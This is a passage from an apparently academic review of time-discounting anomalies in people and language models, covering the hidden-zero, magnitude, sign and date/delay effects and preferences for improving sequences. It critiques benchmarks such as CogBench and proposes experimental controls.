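The finding on exponential discounting conflicts with the close hyperbolic fit that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o. Experimenters can still test for the magnitude effect without knowing which is right, as long as they compare small and large sums at the same delay.

### The hidden-zero effect

A standard question offers $100 now or $140 in one year. The explicit version spells out the zero payments, offering $100 now and nothing in one year, or nothing now and $140 in one year. The payments are identical, but people were markedly more patient with the explicit version in an experiment by Magen, Dweck and Gross, cited by Read and colleagues.

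Wang (2026), in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, explains this by limited attention. A person spreads attention over all the periods in an option and gives more of it to larger rewards. The weight on the reward in period t is

w_t = d_t·e^(u_t/λ) / Σ d_j·e^(u_j/λ)

where u_t is the reward's utility, d_t is an ordinary discount factor, and λ is the cost of shifting attention. The weights within an option add up to 1.

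Suppose utility equals the dollar amount, λ is 100, and the discount factor for one year is 0.6. In the standard question, $100 now gets all the attention and is worth 100. The $140 shares attention with the empty present, so its weight is 0.71 and its value is 99, and the person takes the $100. Adding "and nothing in one year" to the sooner option cuts the weight on the $100 to 0.82 and its value to 82, so the person waits for the $140. Adding "nothing now" to the later option has no effect, because its value already reflects the empty present.

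The same formula implies a magnitude effect, since larger rewards attract more attention. With these numbers, a delayed $14 gets a weight of 0.41, against 0.71 for $140. Someone almost indifferent between $100 and the delayed $140 would therefore clearly prefer $10 to the delayed $14. One mechanism could in principle produce both effects in people. The preprint's explanation for models relies on word meanings instead.

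### Large sums and words about the future

A language model represents each word or phrase as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The preprint reports that the embeddings of large sums lie closer to those of words about delay and the future. It proposes that this closeness makes the models favour the later payment.

By itself this is a correlation, and the training text could explain both the embeddings and the patience without either causing the other. People write about $15 in connection with lunch and about $50,000 in connection with mortgages and pensions. Training on such text would place the embeddings of large sums near those of words about the future. The text would also contain many examples of people planning ahead when a lot of money is involved, from which a model could learn to recommend waiting.

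It also isn't clear why the proposed mechanism would favour the later option when the sums are large, since both options then contain a large sum. The hidden-zero effect is even harder to explain this way. Spelling out the zeros adds a phrase about the future to the sooner option and a phrase about the present to the later one. If closeness to future-related words drove the choice, these additions should favour the sooner option, or at best cancel out.

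To show causation, a researcher would have to change the representation and see whether the choices change. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did part of this with Qwen3-32B, an open model. They recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of short-term and long-term answers, such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They averaged the activity for each kind of answer and used the difference between the averages as a direction, which they added or subtracted while the model answered questions about money.

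Without intervention, the model chose the later payment 55 percent of the time. Pushing it strongly towards the long-term side raised this to 80 percent, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 36 percent. Random directions of the same length had smaller effects that did not consistently favour either side. The training examples contained no choices between sums of money, so this is good evidence that a representation related to time horizon can influence financial choices. Mráz and Shenk caution that the direction may also capture other differences between the answers, such as how abstract or urgent they are.

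Evidence linking large sums to this representation is still missing. A researcher could measure whether replacing $30 with $800 moves the model's activity in the long-term direction, then cancel that movement and see whether the magnitude effect disappears. If the effect disappeared, the semantic explanation would have causal support.

Closeness between embeddings cannot substitute for this test, because information can be present in a model without driving its choices. For example, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read the difference between short-term and long-term answers in a smaller Qwen model most accurately from layer 26, but intervening there had only a weak effect on the model's preferences. Interventions worked best in layers 19 to 22.

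### Rates by reward size

The Kirby questionnaire groups its items by reward size, so it can provide separate discount rates for small, medium and large rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give only one discount rate, k, for each model, 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini. These figures therefore do not show whether the models had a magnitude effect.

Separate figures would still be a weak test, because the delayed rewards range only from $25 to $85. That is a 3.4-fold range, compared with 200-fold in Thaler's study and 100-fold in the experiments by Read and colleagues. If the later sum is 30 percent above the sooner one, the reward for waiting is about $6 at the bottom of the range and $20 at the top, so an effect that comes from absolute differences is likely to be small.

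The questionnaire is also too coarse to measure a small effect in one respondent. If the nine items in each group are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.00016 to 0.25, k rises about 2.5 times from one item to the next. Thaler's rates fell most steeply between $15 and $250, and even at that pace a 3.4-fold increase in the sum would cut the rate by only about half. Halving the rate moves it less than one step, so a model with an effect of that size might answer all three groups in the same pattern.

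The identical scores of Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini probably reflect this coarseness, since all respondents who switch between the same two neighbouring items get the same k. The consistency scores don't show whether the models have a magnitude effect either. All three models scored 93 percent, meaning that 25 of 27 answers agreed with the fitted k. The other two answers could be noise, or they could equally be a magnitude effect, with the model taking the immediate payment on one extra small item and waiting on one extra large item.

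The questionnaire can still detect the effect in people, and Frederick and colleagues list the heroin study among those that found it. Averaging over that study's 116 participants reveals small differences. Asking one model the same questions repeatedly does not help in the same way, because its answers may be nearly identical each time.

Finding the exact sum at which a model switches would avoid the coarse scale, but small models switch too erratically. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the switching sum on each item, Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27. The median k was 0.018, the mean 0.076 and the largest 0.657. With this much variation between items, a twofold difference in k between small and large rewards would be hard to detect.

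Tak and colleagues offered later sums in the same narrow range, and their fitted surfaces do not show the effect of size. Most of their models did not respond to the premium and the delay as expected, so comparing sizes would mean little for those models anyway.

Tests on models can easily use a wider range of sums, since no one has to pay out the money. CogBench, a set of psychology tests for language models, includes items at $500 and $5,000. Mráz and Shenk's grid is better suited to testing the magnitude effect. It pairs an immediate payment with a later one between 1 and 100 times as large, after one of 12 delays from an hour to ten years. Each pair appears at eight scales, so the immediate payment ranges from $30 to $800 while the ratio between the two sums stays fixed.

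This design is almost exactly what a test of the magnitude effect needs, although Mráz and Shenk built it for another purpose. They combined the eight scales when calculating how much larger the later payment had to be, which averages out any effect of size. Splitting their 768 unsteered answers by scale would show whether Qwen3-32B waits more often for $1,200 instead of $800 than for $45 instead of $30.

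## The sign effect, or weaker discounting of losses

The magnitude effect comes from choices between sums that people would receive. People discount less when they have to pay, and many would rather pay immediately than wait.

### One discount rate, opposite answers

Suppose we ask someone to choose between receiving $500 now and $550 in a year, and then between paying $500 now and $550 in a year. The patient choice is to receive the money later, because waiting brings another $50, but to pay now, because delay costs another $50.

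Discounted utility applies a single rate ρ to both questions. The present value of $550 in a year is 550/(1 + ρ), which is less than $500 if ρ is above 10 percent. Someone with a rate that high should take the $500 now and postpone the payment, while someone with a lower rate should wait for the gain and pay at once. A consistent chooser therefore picks "now" for one question and "later" for the other.

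| Gain | Loss | Rate for gains | Rate for losses | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Later | above 10% | above 10% | consistent, impatient |
| Later | Now | below 10% | below 10% | consistent, patient |
| Now | Now | above 10% | below 10% | sign effect |
| Later | Later | below 10% | above 10% | reverse sign effect |

A language model that always picks the earlier date appears to show a perfect sign effect, because it takes gains early and pays losses early. So does a model that always picks the first option, if the experimenter lists the earlier date first. Swapping the order of the options reveals the second pattern. Detecting the first requires a question where "now" is plainly the wrong answer, such as a choice between paying $500 now and paying $50 in a year.

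### Loss aversion and the delay–speedup asymmetry

People often confuse the sign effect with loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. If every loss hurts twice as much, paying $500 now feels like losing $1,000, and paying $550 in a year feels like losing $1,100 in a year. Both payments feel worse in the same proportion, so this simple kind of loss aversion doesn't make anyone more willing to pay early.

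To explain the sign effect, Loewenstein and Prelec's model must also assume that the value function is more elastic for losses than for gains. Increasing a loss from $500 to $550 then adds proportionally more pain than the same increase in a gain adds pleasure, so people pay now to avoid the extra $50. Gain and loss framing in risky choice describes the same outcome in two ways, whereas the sign effect compares receiving money with paying it.

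Another neighbouring effect is the delay–speedup asymmetry. In a 1988 study by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to get it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted an average of $126 to wait a year. Both groups were pricing the same delay. Loss aversion can explain the difference, because the second group was giving up something it already counted on. An experimenter who words the gain question as a delay and the loss question as a speed-up would mix this asymmetry with the sign effect.

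### How much less people discount losses

In a 1981 study, Thaler asked people to imagine a traffic fine and say how much they would pay if they could put it off. Their answers implied much lower discount rates than their answers to questions about gains. *Framing Effects on Time Preferences* cites this and four later studies, the most recent from 2019, as evidence that people discount gains more heavily than losses.

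Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024), in *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, recruited a much larger sample of about 7,000 people online and gave each person one of four versions of a 17-item list. In the gain version, people chose between receiving $100 in three months and receiving a sum today that ranged from $25 to $105 in steps of $5. In the loss version, people chose between paying the same sums. People made an average of 10.3 patient choices for gains and 13.7 for losses.

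Someone with the average gain score would be indifferent between receiving about $74 today and $100 in three months, a discount rate of roughly 230 percent a year, compounded. Someone with the average loss score would be indifferent between paying about $91 today and $100 in three months, a rate of roughly 46 percent a year.

The other two versions mixed gains and losses. One added an immediate $25 loss to both options of the gain list, and the other added an immediate $25 gain to both options of the loss list. If utility is linear, neither addition should matter. The added loss raised the average for the gain list from 10.3 to 11.3, and the added gain barely changed the average for the loss list, from 13.7 to 13.5. So patience depended mostly on whether the $100 in three months was a gain or a loss, and much less on the immediate $25.

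Some people misread the loss questions. Mansell and colleagues excluded 189 participants from the loss version because they seemed to prefer losing more money, compared with four such participants in the gain version. Model experiments need a similar check, since a model that overlooks the word "pay" will answer a loss question as if it were about a gain.

In a 2022 survey of 13,629 people in 61 countries, 40.1 percent of respondents showed the sign effect, and it was the most common anomaly in 49 of the countries. Only 13.8 percent showed a magnitude effect. The survey scaled the sums to local incomes, and Americans saw the $500 and $550 pair. The choices were hypothetical, as they were in the study by Mansell and colleagues.

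The survey also helps to rule out inflation as the cause of the sign effect, since inflation gives people as much reason to postpone payments as to take gains now. In countries with severe hyperinflation, respondents discounted gains extremely steeply but did not discount payments that steeply.

### Paying at once when waiting is free

Under discounted utility, anyone with a positive discount rate should postpone a payment they owe if the amount stays the same. Many people prefer to pay immediately, possibly because dread would make the wait unpleasant.

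The trouble of remembering a bill would work in the same way. Read and colleagues' idea that waiting for a gain carries a fixed burden can be extended to losses. Suppose someone discounts everything at 5 percent a year, and the dread or bother of waiting a year to receive or make any payment is as bad for them as losing $30.

| Choice | Value or cost of the later option today | Answer |
|---|---|---|
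| Receive $500 now or $550 in a year | worth $494 | now |
| Receive $5,000 now or $5,500 in a year | worth $5,208 | later |
| Pay $500 now or $550 in a year | costs $554 | now |
| Pay $500 now or $500 in a year | costs $506 | now |
| Pay $5,000 now or $5,000 in a year | costs $4,792 | later |

The first two rows show a magnitude effect, and the first and third show a sign effect, although the underlying rate is the same in every row. In the fourth row, the person would pay up to $506 now to avoid paying $500 in a year, which implies a rate of about −1 percent. In the last row, $30 is too little to outweigh a year's interest on $5,000, so the person puts off the larger bill.

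The last two rows show the magnitude effect in reverse. People are more patient with larger gains but less patient with larger losses, because they pay small bills at once and postpone big ones. *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues, 2013) cites experiments that found both the reversal and this split between small and large losses.

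They derive it from a different starting point, in which an animal or person tries to earn rewards at the highest possible rate. The value of an outcome r after a delay t is

(r − a·t) / (1 + t/T)

where a is the rate at which rewards have recently arrived and T is the length of past experience over which the chooser averages that rate. The term a·t is what the chooser could have earned while waiting. For a gain it reduces the value of the delayed outcome. A loss of size L enters as −L, so its value is −(L + a·t)/(1 + t/T), and the same term makes waiting worse. The chooser prefers to take the loss now if

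(L + a·t) / (1 + t/T) > L, which simplifies to L < a·T.

If rewards have been arriving at $2 a day and T is 500 days, the chooser pays any bill under $1,000 at once and postpones any larger bill, however long the delay. *Why wait?* (2026) argues that the sign effect can therefore be a rational response to the structure of rewards and hazards rather than a flaw in people's reasoning.

Loewenstein and Prelec's model does not fit the reversal. Its value function is more elastic for larger gains and larger losses, which implies that both are discounted less than smaller ones.

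The reversal is a sharper test for language models than the sign effect alone. A model that decides by the interest rate will treat $500 and $5,000 alike for both gains and losses. A model that has learned to recommend prudence with large sums should be more patient with them, whether they are gains or losses. If large sums simply make the word "later" more likely, as the framing preprint's account of embeddings suggests, the model should wait for large gains and postpone large losses. People show this pattern too. Finding it in a model would therefore count against the first two explanations, but it would not show that the pattern has the same cause in the model as in people. The test would need gains and losses at two sizes each, with the same ratio between the sums throughout.

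### CogBench

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), the first broad test of models to include losses, came close to this design. It used seven psychology experiments to test 35 language models, or 40 in the version published at a machine learning conference. Its discounting questions came from the 61-country survey.

| Item | Sooner option | Later option |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain | receive $500 now | receive $550 in 12 months |
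| Large gain | receive $5,000 now | receive $5,500 in 12 months |
| Loss | pay $500 now | pay $550 in 12 months |
| Present bias | receive $500 in 12 months | receive $600 in 24 months |
| Subadditivity | receive $500 now | receive $700 in 24 months |
| Delay | receive $500 now | wait 12 months for $500 plus $99 |
| Speed-up | pay $100 to receive $600 now | wait 12 months for $600 |

Subadditivity means discounting more over two separate years than over the same two years taken as one interval. The first three items each begin a longer set, in which the later sum can also be 1, 2, 20 or 50 percent larger than the sooner one. The questions include only one size of loss, so they cannot test for a reversed magnitude effect.

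The gain and loss items could still have revealed a sign effect, but Coda-Forno and colleagues report only a single score from 0 to 19 for each model. Each of the three sets contributes up to 5 points, and each of the other four items contributes 1. Adding the scores together hides a sign effect, which is a difference between a respondent's gain and loss scores. With losses scored so that higher means less patient, a respondent with 4 points on each gain set and 0 on losses has a strong sign effect. Another with 2 and 1 on the gain sets and 5 on losses has the reverse effect. Both get 8 points from the three sets. The total also hides the magnitude effect, which is a difference between the two gain sets, and it can't show present bias or subadditivity, which also require comparisons between items.

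The score's treatment of losses is also unclear. In the survey, 0 means always choosing delayed gains and early payments, and 19 means always choosing immediate gains and delayed payments, so the score measures impatience for both gains and losses. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that they use the same system, but they describe 19 as the score for always choosing the sooner amount, with no exception for losses, which would make paying a bill early count as impatient.

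| Respondent | Survey's scoring | Scoring as *CogBench* describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Very patient throughout | 0 | 5 |
| Very impatient throughout | 19 | 14 |
| Always picks the sooner date | 14 | 19 |
| Always picks the later date | 5 | 0 |

If the benchmark's code follows the description, its most extreme scores go to models that ignore whether they are receiving or paying. If the code follows the survey instead, the scores measure impatience and only the description is wrong.

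The printed examples also cast doubt on the follow-up questions. In the survey, someone who takes $500 over $550 next sees a better offer, $600. In the *CogBench* example for large gains, the model takes $5,000 over $5,500, and the next offers are $5,100 and then $5,050. Anyone who turned down $5,500 should also turn down these smaller amounts, so the follow-up questions add no information. The answers in the example may be placeholders, but if the code chooses follow-ups this way, every consistent model scores either 0 or 5 on each gain set.

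The models' scores differed widely. Google's text-bison and Meta's LLaMA-2-70 looked short-sighted, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude and LLaMA-2-70-chat looked far-sighted. GPT-4 scored close to the average person.

GPT-4's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that scores close to the average person may also score close to a random chooser. Coda-Forno and colleagues rescaled the scores so that a random chooser scores 0 and the average person scores 1. Before rescaling, a random chooser averages 9.5 of the 19 points, because the scale is symmetrical. The survey average was 10.3. If they used that as the human figure, the average person scores less than one point above a random chooser.

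The gap between LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version may not reflect a difference in patience either. The chat version was trained further for conversation, which can change how a model handles numbered options. In the printed prompts, the sooner option comes first in every item except the speed-up question. Under the scoring as described, a model gets 18 points for always answering "option 1", which makes it look extremely short-sighted, and 1 point for always answering "option 2", which makes it look extremely far-sighted. Each model answered the questions once, with randomness switched off, and earlier answers stayed in the prompt. Rerunning the questions with the options in both orders and publishing the separate answers would settle most of these doubts.

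### Evidence since CogBench

The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports a sign effect in models. Like the magnitude effect, the sign effect is compatible with the exponential discounting that the preprint also reports.

Most other experiments offered only gains. Tak and colleagues used only monetary rewards, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the gains-only Kirby questionnaire, and *EconEvals* offers a user $100 now or a larger sum later. The evidence for a sign effect in models therefore comes largely from the preprint, and none of these experiments tested whether the magnitude effect reverses for losses.

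### The advice to pay debts early

Even a clear sign effect would be hard to interpret, because "pay $500 now or $550 in a year" looks like a loan at 10 percent interest. Language models are trained on a great deal of personal-finance writing that recommends paying off debt early, and a model could repeat that advice without discounting losses at any particular rate. Dread of a future payment is a less natural explanation for a model than for a person, since a model answering a single prompt does not spend a year waiting to pay.

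A model that followed good financial advice would not show a sign effect on this pair. If savings earn 4 percent, an adviser should recommend paying the $500 now and waiting for the $550 gain, since each choice is worth 10 percent. The effect appears only if the model also takes the $500 gain now. It might do so by following two familiar maxims, that money now is worth more than money later and that it is best to pay off debts early. The first maxim is also a reason to postpone the bill, but a model that applies each maxim only in its usual context would answer "now" both times.

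Some evidence suggests that models asked to imitate how people behave can instead follow advice about how people should behave. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told two Qwen models to answer as a heroin user. Real heroin users discount more steeply than other people, and the persona did make the 4-billion-parameter model more impulsive. But it made the 8-billion-parameter model less impulsive when that model reasoned before answering. The researchers suggest that the larger model drew on stories of recovery. They do not claim that the result holds for other models, and the test involved only rewards, so it supports the debt explanation only by analogy.

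Changing the wording of the prompt would test the debt explanation directly. An interest-free bill is a good first test, because sound advice is to keep the money in a savings account until the bill is due, while the simple maxim is to pay now. A second test could vary the kind of loss. *Framing Effects on Time Preferences* studies how investment and loan contexts affect people's choices, and the same comparison would suit models. If a model pays early when the prompt mentions a loan, but not when the prompt describes the same sums as a fall in the value of an investment, the word "loan" explains much of the early payment.

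A researcher could also adapt a check from *EconEvals*, which states an interest rate in the prompt and tells the model to choose accordingly. If the model must pay either $500 now or $550 in a year, and the rate is 20 percent a year, compounded continuously, the later payment has a present value of about $450, so the correct answer is to postpone. A model that answers the matching gain questions correctly but still pays now can apply a discount rate, so its error comes from something about paying.

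## The date/delay effect, or greater patience with calendar dates

In the date/delay effect, the sums and the timing stay the same and only the description of the time changes. This makes it the clearest sign of incoherence among the four effects, because a chooser could have reasons to treat large sums differently from small ones, or payments differently from receipts.

Suppose someone answers these two questions on 1 December 2026:

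- $100 today, or $110 in 6 months
- $100 today, or $110 on 1 June 2027

Both versions offer the same $110 on the same day, a return of 21 percent a year for waiting. Someone who takes the $100 in the delay version but waits in the date version has a discount rate above 21 percent for the delay and below 21 percent for the date. People tend to have lower discount rates when they are given the date.

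### The effect in people

Read, Frederick and colleagues named the effect in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (2005) and tested it in five experiments. In one, they randomly split 90 students at the London School of Economics into three groups and gave each student four choices between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one. One group saw dates, such as £370 on 26 September 2003 or £450 on 25 June 2004. For the same choice, the second group saw delays of 4 and 13 months, and the third saw delays of 17 and 56 weeks. The students chose the later sum 59 percent of the time with dates, 27 percent with months and 19 percent with weeks.

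The return for waiting was about 30 percent a year in all four pairs. So most choices implied a discount rate below that when the students read dates, but only about a quarter did when they read delays in months.

The table gives the percentage of later choices in this experiment and two others like it.

| Experiment | Return for waiting, per year | Dates | Months | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical sums | 30% | 59 | 27 | not tested |
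| Two participants paid for real | 34% to 48% | 65 | 22 | not tested |
| Hypothetical sums, with both wordings | 24% | 40 | 19 | 21 |

The effect also appeared in a matching task. Read and colleagues asked 160 people to fill in a missing sum or time, and worked out from each answer which option the person would prefer. By this measure, people preferred the later sum 48 percent of the time with dates and 24 percent with delays.

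*Discount Rates for Time versus Dates* (LeBoeuf, 2006) found the same pattern in six more experiments. For example, consumers demanded more money to postpone income when they read the length of the wait than when they read the date. Other researchers have since replicated the effect several times, according to *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026).

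Dates may also change the shape of the discount curve. In their last experiment, Read and colleagues adjusted the sums on a computer screen until each of 89 people was indifferent, and calculated a yearly discount factor

δ = (sooner sum / later sum)^(1/t)

where t is the number of years between the two payments. They did this for four consecutive intervals of equal length. With delays, δ rose from the earlier intervals to the later ones, which is the falling discount rate of hyperbolic discounting. With dates, δ was higher throughout and showed no trend. The few earlier experiments that used dates hadn't found falling rates either.

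Only 39 people saw the dates, so the experiment could have missed a small trend. It also can't show whether dates remove present bias, because every payment was at least a month away. Still, it suggests that some of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting depends on describing time as a delay. The same could be true of models. The close hyperbolic fit for GPT-4o in *Utility Engineering* came from questions about delays in months, and nobody has repeated them with dates.

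### Why dates make people more patient

Read and colleagues start from the idea that stating a delay draws attention to the length of the wait, while stating a date draws attention to when the money arrives and its value then. This fits the experiment in which people saw both wordings, where adding the date to the delay made almost no difference to their choices.

The idea that dates turn attention away from time doesn't easily account for the results of the matching task, where people had to consider both time and money to fill in the blank. Bröder and Krauß also describe later eye-tracking studies in which people looked at the time for longer when it was a date. That could simply mean that dates are harder to read, but it isn't what one would expect if they drew attention away from time.

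Another possibility is that people underestimate how far away a date is. On 8 December, Read and colleagues told students that a 12-week-old baby weighed 13 pounds. One group guessed that he would weigh 29.3 pounds "when he is 36 weeks old", while another guessed that he would weigh only 24.7 pounds "on May 5". However, the baby would turn 36 weeks old in 24 weeks, and 5 May was only about 21 weeks away. At the growth rate the first group assumed, this difference explains nearly two pounds of the gap.

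Bröder and Krauß tested the same idea more carefully. They gave people six seconds to say which of two periods, such as "21 days" and "January 29", was shorter. In their better experiment, with 80 people, a period given by its end date seemed about 7 percent shorter than the same period given in days. An earlier experiment found 17 percent, but its periods were too similar in length to give a stable estimate.

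This bias is probably too small to explain the whole effect. Suppose people discount exponentially and dates make every wait feel 7 percent shorter. In the experiment with a 30 percent return, replacing months with dates would change the choices only of people with discount rates between 30 and about 33 percent. Even a 17 percent bias would extend the range only to 37 percent. Yet the share of later choices rose by 32 percentage points, and so many students are unlikely to have had rates in such a narrow range.

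Similarity may explain the shape of the curve. Three months and 16 months look very different, while 29 August 2003 and 24 September 2004 look fairly close. Delays also look more alike as they grow, so 11 and 12 months seem closer than 1 and 2 months. Two dates don't become more alike when both move a year later, so there is less reason for the discount rate to fall.

### The unit effect

Changing "6 months" to "26 weeks" or "182 days" also leaves the payment unchanged, but each version gives the length of the wait. Any resulting change in choices is a unit effect, which is separate from the date/delay effect. People tend to see a difference as larger in smaller units because the numbers are bigger. One and two weeks differ by 1, while 7 and 14 days differ by 7.

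The evidence that units affect patience is mixed. Stevens, Goh and Cully found in *Framing attributes in similarity judgments and intertemporal choices* that people judged delays in weeks to be more similar than the same delays in days, but made much the same choices. The gap between months and weeks in the first London experiment was not statistically significant. By contrast, an experiment by DeHart and Odum, summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, found that people discounted more when delays were given in days than in ordinary calendar units, and less when they were given as dates.

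The measured date/delay effect may therefore depend on the unit chosen for the delay. Mráz and Shenk used day counts where they could because "in a year" has calendar associations that "in 365 days" does not, but they did not test whether this mattered. A test on models should state the same delay in months, in weeks and in days. If the answers to the date question differ from the answers to all three versions, the unit alone cannot explain the gap.

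### What a date question requires of a model

No published experiment appears to have tested a language model for the date/delay effect. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* covers other framing effects, and Tak and colleagues described every wait as a delay rather than a calendar date.

People who saw both the date and the delay chose almost as if they had seen only the delay. A reasoning model may therefore show little or no effect if it begins by working out that 1 June 2027 is six months away, because it then has both descriptions in its text before it chooses, whereas a model that must answer immediately has only the date.

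To convert a date into a wait, a model needs today's date, but its training data end before then. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that stating the year in the prompt solves only part of the problem. After they trained a small model to use the stated year, it named the correct year for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, which ran from 1900 to 2250. But when it continued phrases such as "In 2024 there", its choice of "was" or "will" matched the stated year only 1.7 percent of the time. The best result among the other models was 53 percent. The wide range of years made this a much harder test than correcting a model by a year or two.

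An error about the current year can produce a false result in either direction. If a model treats the current date as December 2024, then $110 on 1 June 2027 is two and a half years away, and waiting for it earns only 3.9 percent a year. Taking the $100 would look like a reverse date/delay effect. If both payments have dates, as in the London experiments, the error makes both seem further away. A hyperbolic chooser is more patient when both payments are further away, so the result would look like a genuine date/delay effect. Reusing the original questionnaire would be worse, because a model could treat its 2003 and 2004 dates as past.

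The model must also do the date arithmetic correctly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) treats counting days within a month as easy, but mental calculation across months and leap years as unreliable. *PRIMETIME* (2025) tests date addition on its own by asking models to add 250 days to a date. In *SPAN* (2025), where models converted dates between calendars, accuracy fell sharply for future dates, which discounting questions always use.

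Models can also fail when a question gives an interval instead of a date. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) replaced years such as "2019" with phrases such as "5 years ago" in factual questions. Llama 3.1 answered 26.3 percent of the original questions correctly, but only 13.2 percent correctly in both forms. The two descriptions are therefore not interchangeable for a model, although these questions did not test patience.

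### How models represent years

The closest evidence on how models judge the distance between dates comes from Li, Yao and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, a paper at the AAAI-26 conference. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The ratings of most models fitted best with a distance measured from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, this distance is

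| log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

With the reference year R set to 2025, the distance between 2027 and 2028 is 0.41, while the distance between 2037 and 2038 is 0.08. Years seem closer together the further they are from the reference year. This pattern is clearer in larger models.

The reference year is less certain. Li and colleagues fixed it at 2025 for all models because estimating it along with the rest of the formula gave results they could not interpret. A separate method gave a fairly clear reference year for five models, from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

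These results do not establish a date/delay effect, since the models made no choices about money and did not compare dates with delays. Most of them also judged plain numbers on a logarithmic scale, so they might compress "120 months" and "132 months" much as they compress two distant years, and then answer similarly under both wordings. If the compression of years affected choices, discount rates would fall over longer waits even with dates, unlike the pattern in people. The ratings also do not show how the models would treat two dates in the same year.

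### Controls and a worked example

A fair test should state today's date in the prompt and keep it the same for both wordings. Many open models receive the current date automatically, and Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, show that this date can change their answers. When they varied only the date, using plausible dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 percent of benchmark items switched between right and wrong. Moving it by one day switched 4.3 percent. Overall scores moved by only about two percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out.

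The test should therefore use many pairs and several stated dates, including different years. *Dating the Model* (2026) offers a template. It moved the stated date through 2024 for nine models and kept everything else fixed. "In 6 months" describes the same wait whatever today's date is, so any change in the answers to that version shows how much the stated date matters by itself. A date/delay effect should be larger than that change. The dates should also be unambiguous, because "6/1/2027" could mean 1 June or 6 January. *Date Fragments* (2025) studies the related problem that a date's format affects how it is split into pieces before the model processes it.

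The experimenter should ask for the interval in a separate prompt, because asking in the same conversation would put the delay next to the date and could remove the effect. Swapping the order of the options matters here too, because a model may ignore the time. In the deadline test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, only models such as Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably chose the payment that could arrive in time.

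For the pair at the start of this section, assume that the prompt gives the date as 1 December 2026 and that the model's choices stay the same when the options swap places. The correct interval is six months, or 182 days.

| Choice with "in 6 months" | Choice with "on 1 June 2027" | Interval the model gives | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $110 | 6 months | date/delay effect |
| $110 | $100 | 6 months | reverse effect |
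| $100 | $110 | 5 months | possible arithmetic error |
| $110 | $100 | 18 months | possible arithmetic error |
| Either | Either | the date has passed | unusable |
| Same as with the date | Same as with the delay | 6 months | no effect visible at this sum |

A small arithmetic error can produce the same pattern as the effect. If the model miscalculates the date as five months away, the implied annual return for waiting is 26 percent instead of 21. A model with a constant discount rate of 25 percent would then take the $100 in the delay version and wait in the date version. If the model miscalculates the date as 18 months away, the implied annual return is only 6.6 percent, and a model with a constant discount rate of 15 percent would show the reverse pattern.

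Identical choices do not rule out an effect either. A model that discounts at 40 percent for delays and 25 percent for dates would take the $100 in both versions. It would switch to the later payment at about $118 with a delay and $112 with a date, so the experimenter has to vary the later sum to find the difference.

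## The preference for improving sequences

The tests for the other three effects compare single payments. A salary is a series of payments, and discounted utility predicts that people will want the largest ones first if the total is fixed. In most experiments, people choose to have them last.

### What a rising wage costs

One five-year job pays a yearly wage that rises from $23,000 to $27,000, and another pays the same wages in falling order. The table gives the present value of each wage at 5 percent interest, with the first wage paid today.

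| Payment | Rising wage | Present value | Falling wage | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $23,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| In 1 year | $24,000 | $22,857 | $26,000 | $24,762 |
| In 2 years | $25,000 | $22,676 | $25,000 | $22,676 |
| In 3 years | $26,000 | $22,460 | $24,000 | $20,732 |
| In 4 years | $27,000 | $22,213 | $23,000 | $18,922 |
| Total | $125,000 | $113,206 | $125,000 | $114,092 |

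Choosing the rising wage costs $886, or a little under 1 percent. The falling wage is better however patient the worker is. Someone on the falling wage could save $4,000 of the first payment and $2,000 of the second, draw on the savings in the last two years, and spend exactly what the rising wage would have paid each year, with $1,077 left over at the end.

People prefer a rising wage to a falling one even when the jobs are otherwise identical. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) asked museum visitors about such jobs in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, and *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) reports that 83 percent preferred a rise from $23,000 to $27,000 to the reverse. Loewenstein and Sicherman also tested whether people were making a mistake and would change their minds after hearing the savings argument for falling wages. *Negative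 Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991) reports that the argument had little effect on what people preferred.

### Dinners, aunts and weekends

The effect also occurs with outcomes other than money. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners, and 86 percent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those who preferred the French restaurant, 80 percent wanted the dinner in one month rather than two. But when they were also offered a Greek dinner on the other date, 57 percent chose to have the French dinner second.

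The pattern was the same when the other dinner was a meal at home. Most people eat at home on most nights, so mentioning it hardly changes their options. Similarly, in the hidden-zero effect, people become more patient when the question states what happens at the other date.

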